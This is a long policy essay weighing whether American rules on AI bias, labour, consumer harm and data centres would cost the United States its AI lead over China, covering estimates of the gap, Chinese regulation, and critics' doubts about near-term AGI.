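The exception would be what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, in which the first country with superintelligence could permanently overpower all the others. Bessent has warned of this. Sheehan told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept, though he agrees that each country has reason to keep going while the other does. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, Chinese developers would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself.

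Some serious analysts worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove the rival's ability to strike back, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk*. If they are right, even a short lead could matter enormously. But that worry concerns the most capable models and seems to have little bearing on software that screens tenants.

### Market share

China competes most openly for customers. Osaji describes a strategy of making AI cheap, easy to export and "open-weight", meaning anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. VandeHei reports that in September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, came from Chinese firms. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) reports that China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1 percent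 for the United States, although patents are a poor guide to whose products people want.

Chinese writers also talk of an AI race, in terms similar to those American lobbyists use. Zhou describes an escalating "model race" and fierce competition for the commanding heights of the future. He boasts that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth in an independent ranking of 189 models, ahead of one of Anthropic's. He also presents free Chinese models as a serious challenge to American companies that charge for access to closed models. But he is writing about competition in products and industrial strength, not a race to superintelligence.

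China has reasons to spread AI through its economy that do not depend on competition with the United States. Its population is shrinking and aging, youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and domestic demand is weak. Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, quoted in Transformer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to constraints on the industry and government policy.

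Critics of the race often miss how much its definition matters. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection that China isn't pursuing AGI applies to the Biden officials who feared a Chinese AGI. It doesn't answer Trump's advisers, who have mostly defined victory as getting the world to run on American chips and software, and several of whom doubt that AGI is close. By their definition, China is plainly in the race and doing well. More relevant questions are whether one country has to lose when customers can buy from both, and whether the rule under discussion affects foreign sales at all.

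### Civilizations

Some Americans describe the competition with China as larger than a contest over weapons or sales. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", as Povolny (2025) recounts in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*.

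As a research fellow for the AI Now Institute, Kerry McInerney followed news coverage of the AI race through daily alerts in 2022 and 2023, concentrating on American media. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), she argues that talk of an AI arms race reuses older images of Asia. One is the "Yellow Peril", the Western fear that Asian peoples would overrun the West. Another is "techno-Orientalism", a term scholars coined in 1995 for Western anxiety about a technologically advanced Japan.

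McInerney's examples include Richard Moore, an Air Force general who said in 2023 that America was a Judeo-Christian society with a moral compass and that "not everybody" has one. A journalist who worked with Eric Schmidt's commission traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of Chinese citizens. Such language turns a dispute between governments into one between peoples, which makes cooperation look hopeless. It also casts suspicion on Chinese Americans. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japan for layoffs in the car industry, two autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. McInerney sees a later case in the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and was supposed to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

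Her most useful comparison is with Japan, because Japan was a democracy and an ally, and many Americans still saw its success as a threat to their way of life. But China has an authoritarian government and a military that might one day fight the United States, so not all of today's alarm can be left over from the 1980s. McInerney herself writes that criticism of the Party's authoritarian structures and state violence remains legitimate. She selected the articles she thought pertinent, so her paper can't show how common such language is. She also doesn't examine how China uses AI. Her argument helps explain why Americans may believe in a Chinese threat on thin evidence, but the threat could still be real even if they describe it in ugly terms.

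For China to take part in this contest, its leaders would have to present AI as a struggle between civilizations. In public, Xi does the opposite. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, and he called for civilizations to learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Let AI Keep Improving the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026). The speech was diplomacy, much of it aimed at poorer countries that China hopes will adopt its technology. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was less optimistic in September, when he warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and could threaten the country's ideological security. But fearing for the Party's hold on China is quite different from planning to defeat the West.

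### The rules Chinese companies face

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke complain that American policymakers also hear that China has little intention of regulating AI, a claim that has been false for years. If it were true, any American rule would handicap American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

China's personal information law took effect in November 2021. It requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for using people's data, and to assess the impact before using that data for automated decisions. When the US Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that impact assessments could set America back in its race with China, Chinese companies already had to carry them out.

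Chinese regulators have also penalized the country's own technology giants in antitrust cases. In 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.

Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that scholars often call China's AI rules "vertical", in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" law. China regulates one kind of system at a time rather than all of them under a single law. Rules on recommendation algorithms came first, in 2022. They let users turn off personalized recommendations, forbid unreasonable price discrimination, and require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must take steps against discrimination, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.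 Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. Many accountability critics would welcome several of these duties in the United States.

The critics would not welcome other parts of the same 2023 rules, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine the state. Chinese open models often censor sensitive political topics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

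Enforcement usually mixes state control with protecting users. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for illegally collecting data, including passengers' face scans. Passengers had a real grievance, but the investigation had begun within days of Didi's listing its shares in New York, and regulators also accused the company of endangering national security. The Alibaba case came a few months after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulators. Ordinary people do sometimes win, as in 2020, when a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of a law professor who had sued it. But control takes priority when it conflicts with users' rights, and Chinese users have no independent legislature or free press to turn to when the government misuses their data.

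Defenders of the race argument can still reply that a government that writes rules to suit itself can relax them when they get in the way, whereas an American company may face private lawsuits and state prosecutors whatever the federal government wants. In 2025 China passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, a sign that it was relaxing its control to help growth. China's rules on generative AI also exempt research and systems not yet offered to the public, so they barely affect the training of new models. Chinese law therefore answers complaints about privacy and discrimination rules better than it answers complaints about a bill like California's SB 1047.

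### Surveillance and the critics

Critics of the AI race can seem to be excusing China, whose government has used AI for some of the world's worst surveillance. In Xinjiang, police have used face recognition, phone searches and a central data platform to track Uyghurs and select people for investigation and detention. In 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese technology companies for their part in the repression.

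The accountability critics don't deny any of this. Whittaker and colleagues, who want to hold both countries to account, complain that arguments about which state is worse end in "whataboutery". They add that these arguments hide the people inside China who resist, such as gig workers who speak out about grueling conditions and residents who object to face recognition in their housing complexes. That is a fair point, and it improves on the usual picture of a docile public.

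But the critics give Chinese abuses little space. Whittaker and colleagues spend a few sentences on them in an essay mostly about American rhetoric, and McInerney sets the subject aside. The critics say even less about military use. An American group has good reason to concentrate on American companies, which it has some hope of influencing. Still, a reader who knew China only from this literature would underestimate how far its government has gone, and a senator who has followed Xinjiang for years may stop listening to the critics.

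A fuller account would barely weaken the critics' argument. What happened in Xinjiang is a strong reason to deny chips and cameras to the Chinese police, but it doesn't justify letting an American landlord use untested face recognition. It also counts against Zuckerberg's old warning that American companies could fall behind in face recognition.

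## Whether rules on bias, labor and consumer harm would cost the United States its lead

Even if China is racing in every sense that matters, it doesn't follow that an American rule against biased hiring software would hand it the lead. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, grants the rivalry and asks what else would have to be true. He calls the policy of giving up oversight in order to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and he argues that it makes sense only if three premises all hold:

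- Durable lead: a burst of speed from deregulation can become a lasting technological gap that rivals can't quickly close.
- Drag: rules cost developers enough time or money to matter, so removing them makes developers noticeably faster.
- Net security benefit: getting to the frontier first makes a country safer, by more than fast and lightly supervised deployment endangers it.

Abiri has in mind mostly safety rules for advanced models, such as licensing, disclosure and mandatory "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The accountability critics mostly want rules about hiring, work and consumers, which may slow developers by a very different amount.

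### How large the lead is

Abiri's main figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model's rating was 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7 percent higher in February 2025. According to Business Today (2026), the next edition of the index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed". If both editions measured the gap in the same way, it widened slightly after February 2025.

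*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, says Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. These figures are hard to reconcile with Stanford's 2.7 percent in March. Percentages are also a poor way to measure the gap, because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the differences mean anything. Adding a thousand points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing which answers people prefer.

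Officials usually measure the American lead in months. In June 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, put it at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). A month earlier CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind, though DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months.

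The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, and private ones are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed the best closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Open models are only a rough stand-in for Chinese ones, though many of the best are Chinese.

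To combine its tests, CAISI used a statistical method that gives each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two, so models that perform similarly on easy tasks can differ widely on hard ones. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

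In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release upset the belief in Washington and Silicon Valley that China was six to 12 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 estimated the gap in three ways. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted toward everyday coding and office tasks, and about five months behind on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI. Both figures measure how long ago an American model was this good. Looking forward, scaling01 estimated that the leading Chinese developers would need almost nine months to match a model that Anthropic had announced in April.

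The gap also depends on the field. American and British government testers found Kimi K3 well below the best models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). None of these comparisons includes models that companies have finished but not released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Sacks's estimate of six to nine months was therefore reasonable, though near the high end for some kinds of work. Most of the broad measures of 2026 fall between four and nine months.

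### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri thinks AI spreads too fast for any lead to last. In two years, the price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs and countries, and export controls have pushed Chinese companies to do more with fewer chips. The United States has about ten times China's AI computing power, yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones.

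Another shortcut for Chinese developers is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

All this supports Abiri's view that a particular model's advantage disappears within months, but the country's advantage has lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, whose data for this comparison run to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier from 2023 on came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A country can stay ahead even if rivals soon match each of its models, as long as it keeps releasing better ones. Defenders of the race argument therefore need to show only that staying several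 months ahead is worth something and that rules could end that lead, not that a burst of deregulation would produce a permanent gap.

Both sides can also cite a short lead. Abiri concludes that a few months are not worth permanent risks, while Sacks concludes that a country only a few months ahead can't give up any of that time. Who is right depends on how many months the United States would lose under a given rule, which can't be determined from the size of the lead.

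Late in 2026 the gap seemed likely to widen. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next large model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both accounts to unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to restrict that access. These reports count against Abiri's view that export controls do little. They also pose a problem for Sacks, because the lead was growing through a new federal restriction and the companies' own defenses, neither of which required giving up any protection for American workers or consumers.

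### Whether rules slow developers

Abiri's evidence that good rules can speed up innovation comes mostly from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator let firms try new products under its supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. California's rules on car emissions helped create the market in which Tesla grew.

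The first two examples show that a quick regulator is better than a slow one, but not that regulation is better than none. The sandbox sped up a licensing system that already existed. A review of 9.9 months would last longer than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, as early evidence about AI regulation. In that survey, 57 percent of institutional investors said that clear rules were the main thing that would help the market grow.

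His AI examples are weaker. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from led to a 58 percent cut in the time it needed to clear outside data for use. That is a real saving, but it is one company's account of its own program. He also notes that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed its security. He uses this to show that China regulates too, but it also shows that requiring approval before release can delay a developer by about as long as the United States is ahead.

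Abiri's argument is stronger on Europe, which defenders of the race argument often cite as a warning. He draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small firms. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and concludes that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do. If he is right, each rule's effect on the American lead has to be judged separately.

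### A duty to test hiring software

A state could require a yearly discrimination test for any software that ranks or rejects job applicants. New York City has had a law of this kind since 2023. Such a law applies to employers that use the software and, in practice, to the vendors that sell it to them. It would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic if they screened their own applicants this way or sold a hiring product, but it would not apply to training a model.

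The core of the test is arithmetic. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the software selects 180 men and 80 women for interviews. The men's rate is 30 percent and the women's is 20 percent, or two thirds of the men's. A rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats anything below four fifths as a warning sign. The employer would then have to find out why the rates differ. The software might be penalizing gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers. An auditor needs records of who applied and who got through, but doesn't need to know how the underlying model was trained.

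The cost depends on how the state writes the rule, but the total is small even under high assumptions. If 300 vendors each paid $100,000 a year for an audit and 20,000 employers in the state each spent $5,000 on notices, records and staff time, the total would be $130 million. The five large technology companies that invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025 spent that much about every three and a half hours. If all fifty states passed equally costly laws and none accepted another's audit, the total would be $6.5 billion, or about a week of the companies' investment. Employers and software vendors would pay most of it, rather than the companies that train frontier models.

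Delay matters more to the race than money does, and the test causes almost no delay because it applies to a finished product in use. If the software fails, the vendor can change the software's criteria or stop selling it in that state, while the developer of the underlying model keeps training the next model.

Some versions of the law would affect developers more. Many hiring products now use a general model from a frontier developer, and a vendor might ask that developer for documents about how the model behaves, which is a modest burden. But a law could make the developer responsible for every employer's use of its model. A general model has thousands of uses, and no company can test them all before release, so such a law could delay releases or lead developers to forbid hiring uses. Legislators can avoid this by putting the duty on the company that turns the model into a hiring tool and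 on the employer that relies on it.

### Workplace monitoring and chatbots

A typical rule on workplace monitoring would require employers to tell workers what software records about them and to have a person review any decision to fire someone based on those records. Most of the burden would fall on warehouses, call centers and delivery companies, which would spend more staff time and might discipline workers more slowly. The rule would hardly affect frontier developers except as employers. A strict consent rule could affect AI training by making it harder to collect recordings of people doing office work, which could help teach AI systems to do it. But these recordings are only one kind of training data, and a developer could still pay volunteers for them.

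Chatbot rules affect frontier developers more directly, because several companies that train the best models also run the most popular chatbots. A state might require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, respond safely to users who talk about suicide, and limit sexual or manipulative conversations with minors. The company would have to build these safeguards, test them and keep them working in each new version. Most of this work comes after the main training run, so it takes engineers and some computing power from other projects but doesn't stop the company from training its next model.

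Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to comply with a chatbot rule, but scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the apparent gap with Chinese models. That testing covers much more than a consumer rule would require, and companies choose to do much of it. Adding a disclosure label would take a tiny fraction of that time, but waiting for a government official to approve each release could take far longer, as it did for Baidu.

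### Limits on data centers

The race argument is much stronger against a limit on data centers than against rules on bias, labor or consumer harm. Developers need computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers. A document OpenAI took to the White House described a five-gigawatt data center, which the company estimated could cost $100 billion. A law that stopped such projects would directly restrict frontier developers, whatever its sponsors' reasons.

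If losing overseas computing power would add six months or more to the time between Moonshot's releases, a shortage could presumably slow an American developer too. The comparison is inexact because Moonshot would lose computing power it already uses, while a moratorium on new construction would leave American companies with everything they have already built. Any slowdown would start small and grow for as long as the moratorium lasted.

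A rough calculation gives a lower figure. It assumes that America's tenfold advantage in computing power accounts for its average lead of seven months, and that each doubling of that advantage adds the same amount of time. If American capacity stood still while China's doubled, the advantage would fall to fivefold and the lead would shrink by about two months. The estimate is crude because talent and money also matter, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. But two months would be a substantial share of the lead, and a longer freeze would reduce it further.

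Food & Water Watch claims that the United States can compete without the largest data centers. That may be true for AI in machines and cheap products, but it is hard to believe for the most advanced models, because Moonshot and Z.AI both want more computing power than they can get.

Narrower rules are easier to defend. If one county refuses a site, the project may just move to the next county, although refusals by a hundred counties would begin to resemble a national limit. Making a developer pay $1 billion for the power lines and water systems it needs would add 1 percent to the cost of a $100 billion project, and might speed up construction if neighbors stopped objecting. Environmental review falls somewhere in between, because it could take two months or two years.

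Supporters of a national moratorium can still argue that cheaper electricity, clean water and time to write safeguards are worth a smaller lead. That is a respectable position, but those who hold it should acknowledge that they would be giving up some of the lead, rather than dismiss the race as only a pretext.

### The case that costs add up

Every company faces more than one rule, so estimating the cost of each rule separately can hide their combined cost. A vendor of hiring software may also have to comply with privacy laws, chatbot laws and rules on workplace data, and it has to read them all to find out which ones apply. According to Abiri, the Center for Data Innovation argued in a 2021 report on the European Union's AI law that such duties act as an overhead on all AI spending. Companies pay for compliance procedures and formal assessments, and they also forgo the projects that money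 would have funded.

Small firms suffer most, as Thierer warned, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A startup with revenue of $2 million that needed a separate $30,000 audit in each of ten states would spend 15 percent of its revenue on audits, while a competitor with revenue of $2 billion would spend 0.015 percent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a precedent. Congress aimed it at risky behavior on Wall Street, but 90 percent of small banks in one survey reported higher compliance costs afterward, and many stopped offering certain mortgages and credit lines. Abiri himself cites this as an example of harmful regulation. The next important idea in AI may come from a startup, so a rule that doesn't affect frontier models today could still weaken the country's position later.

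Rules can also slow adoption, and this may be the defenders' best argument, since China's own strategy is mostly about using AI widely. If the contest is over adoption, a rule should be judged by its effect on adoption rather than on frontier training. A hospital, bank or factory that fears a lawsuit may put off buying AI for years, and the country would lose the productivity gains. Developers would also lose sales, which help pay for the next model.

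The Center for Data Innovation has also argued against slowing AI down in general. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026 by the center's director, Daniel Castro, argues that better AI gives researchers better tools for finding software flaws, testing safeguards and understanding how models work, so holding back capability can hold back safety. Castro was answering people who fear human extinction, and he objected that nobody has an empirical basis for the probabilities they assign to it. He contrasted such fears with risks "that can be measured and studied", which he said warrant serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability.

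A test of hiring software meets that standard fairly well, because it measures discrimination in hiring and doesn't require anyone to stop development. Castro doesn't discuss such rules in the article, and he opposes conflicting state laws, but his reasoning there is a much stronger argument against a pause than against an audit.

The worry about small firms is sound, and it should change how legislators write these rules. They could let one audit satisfy every state, exempt the smallest vendors or publish a standard testing method that costs little to follow. If the ten states in the example accepted the same audit, the startup would pay $30,000 instead of $300,000. An exemption would leave some people unprotected, since a small vendor's software can reject as many people as a large one's. None of these remedies requires dropping the duty to test.

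The adoption argument depends on how much a law covers. A law as broad as Colorado's original act could discourage the use of AI in a large part of the economy. A law on hiring software alone covers much less, and it is hard to see how faster screening of job applicants would help the United States compete with China. Rules may also encourage adoption where people distrust the technology, which was one of the Chamber of Commerce's reasons for wanting a national privacy law in 2024.

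### What the extra speed would be worth

Dropping a rule would be justified only if the time gained also made the country safer on balance. Abiri argues that dropping safety rules would make it less safe. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Rules that make companies label synthetic images, explain how their platforms spread them and pay for foreseeable harm would help against similar fakes. He also worries that within a few years models could help small groups make biological weapons. If capabilities spread as quickly as he says, a country that races without safeguards will soon face rivals with the same dangerous tools.

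A defender of the race argument could answer that a few months' warning is what a country needs to protect itself. The first developer of a model that finds software flaws can repair its own country's systems before others have such a model. This is a good reason to value a lead in cyber capability, although the lead may be short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

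Abiri's security argument is less useful to the accountability critics than it seems. Dropping a hiring audit wouldn't expose the country to sabotage or a new weapon. It would hurt applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, which is reason enough to want the audit without invoking national security. The critics' case on bias and labor depends instead on whether the rules slow frontier AI development. If a rule doesn't slow it, dropping the rule brings no extra speed to weigh against the harm. The security argument does partly apply to chatbot rules, since measures against impersonation and fraud can protect national security as well as consumers.

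### Which rules the critics' reply covers

The critics' reply is strongest for rules about how companies use AI on people, such as hiring tests, notice of workplace monitoring, human review of firings, and limits on software that screens tenants or sets prices. These rules can impose serious costs on small vendors, but they have little direct effect on the training of frontier models. A legislator who is told that such a rule would make the United States lose the race should ask which developer it would delay and by how long.

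The critics' argument that rules wouldn't cost the United States its lead also works for most consumer rules on chatbots, provided that companies can keep building while they comply, without waiting for permission. The argument is weaker when a law makes the developer of a general model liable for everything its customers do.

The reply doesn't cover rules that limit what developers need for training or control when they may release a model. The clearest example is a national halt to data centers, but strict limits on training data and slow licensing of new models also count. Some of these rules may still be worth having, but their supporters have to say how long the delay would be and show that the benefit justifies it. Companies that oppose the rules should also say how long a delay they expect.

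## What doubt about near-term AGI adds to the argument

A lead of a few months matters most if the companies are about to build AGI. Many accountability critics doubt that they are, and they have at least four different reasons:

- Definition: AGI is too vague to be the finish line of a race.
- Method: the way companies build AI now will not produce it.
- Pace: even very capable AI will change society slowly.
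- Distraction: talk of AGI draws attention from present harm, whether or not AGI ever comes.

Few critics rely equally on all four arguments. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, mostly use the arguments about definition and distraction, and Timnit Gebru mostly uses the one about distraction. The AI Now Institute adds the argument about method. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for the argument about pace, and they expect AI to transform the economy.

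### A finish line without a definition

Hanna and Bender (2025) collected the industry's definitions of AGI in *The Myth of AGI*. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg said he had no short definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could make $100 billion in profit. A chatbot that couldn't do most jobs would meet that definition if it could make that much.

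The disagreement widened in 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said that large language models would never get there, as Fortune (2026) reported. At about the same time, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived, because the models show the breadth and depth that people accept as general intelligence in one another. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputed that claim, tracing it to the theory that a machine is intelligent if it behaves as if it is. By August, Sam Altman was saying that the world was already in "the Singularity", which usually means the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Bender and Hanna discussed his claim in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026),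 an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

Within eight months, prominent people said that AGI had already arrived, that it was still to come, and that it was out of reach. A government that set out to reach AGI before China would have no agreed way of knowing whether it had succeeded, so the objection about AGI's definition is at least as strong now as it was in 2025.

Doubts about AGI don't rule out a race, though, because people can describe what they fear without using the term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the usual reasoning. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on how fast human researchers think. The first country to reach that point uses each improved system to speed up the next improvement, so its lead grows. Even a small lead could then become impossible to close. This reasoning doesn't require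 a definition of AGI, only the testable claim that AI can take over AI research.

### Whether current methods can get there

In 2025, most AI researchers shared the critics' doubts about current methods. In a survey published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. *The AGI Mythology*, part of the AI Now Institute's June 2025 report, relied on this survey and also reports that 84 percent considered the neural network designs behind large models insufficient for AGI. Fortune (2025) cited a majority of over three-quarters as support for LeCun's view that bigger language models alone would not reach human level.

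The survey was good evidence of what researchers believed early in 2025, but it was weaker evidence about when AGI might arrive than AI Now suggested. Scaling up means building the same kind of model with more data and computing power. A researcher who expected someone to find a better method within three years, and AGI to follow soon afterward, could have been among the 76 percent.

AI Now also cited a deeper objection, which it attributes to Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell and others. On this view, large models cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. The institute also complained that companies measured progress with closed-ended questions with known answers. Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, had compared this to testing for obedient students.

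That objection is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of autumn 2026. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) reports that these include several problems he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. They were in percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through random networks. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

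Nobody had written these answers down for a model to repeat. One can still call a new proof a remix of known techniques, but the same is true of most human proofs. The idea that language models only rearrange existing material has proved a poor guide to what they can do, even though it may fairly describe how they work.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) is the fiercest reply to OpenAI's release. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own work. DeMillo and Lipton now call the 722 manuscripts industrial pollution, because human attention is scarce and so many unreadable proofs use it up. Mathematicians have reason to worry about that, but the argument is about what proofs are for and gives no reason to think that machines can't find them.

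Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and learn which ones worked. No such check exists for a hospital's staffing plan or a choice of research topic. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In mid-2026 they ran their first tests of whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the tests with better models.

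The doubt about method is therefore much weaker than it was when AI Now published its report. The remaining uncertainty is whether success on checkable problems will carry over to everything else. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the confident claim that AGI is nowhere in sight.

### How quickly capable AI changes things

Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI being weak. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan compared AI to the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, and so to set the pace at which AI changes society.

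Their best evidence comes from software. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all code, software output would surge and engineers would lose their jobs. Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's measurements of how far AI had taken over the company's work, wrote that many companies have since roughly reached that point. Yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. His explanation is that people hand over whatever they can specify as a task and are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still has to get done. Anthropic's measurements still showed none of its work at the highest level of automation.

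The October proofs fit this view fairly well. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) considered them major progress but knew of no direct practical use for any. One gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect practical uses once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. DeMillo and Lipton also describe a human bottleneck when they complain about scarce attention, although they draw a gloomier conclusion.

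Narayanan thinks his framework holds until some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without people. He argues that even then no single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work, but he takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to suggest regulating fully closed loops. He also allows that agents may soon overcome the weaknesses his colleagues found in their research. The most worried supporters of the race have this kind of break in mind. Progress in AI research could therefore undermine the argument about pace at the frontier, even if offices and hospitals go on changing slowly.

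The argument about pace also helps the critics' opponents, more than the critics may like. If use matters more than invention, getting a model first is worth less, and a short Chinese lead would be less alarming. But a country that adopted AI slowly would lose more, which supports the complaint that broad rules discourage adoption. Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. Some accountability critics distrust Kapoor and colleagues in turn. The education writer Watters (2026) rejected the label "normal technology" altogether in a November lecture, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

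### Whether talk of AGI crowds out present harm

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that would solve everything seems to justify any sacrifice made to build it. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed the emissions from data centers, arguing that AGI has the best chance of dealing with climate change. The institute adds that such talk makes technologists the experts on every subject. Nurses, who know what happens on a ward, then have less say in how hospitals use AI.

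In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. AI Now counts the program as a failure. The episode shows that fear of a competitor can lead a government to fund a technology that isn't ready. It doesn't settle whether today's technology is ready, and much of it plainly works.

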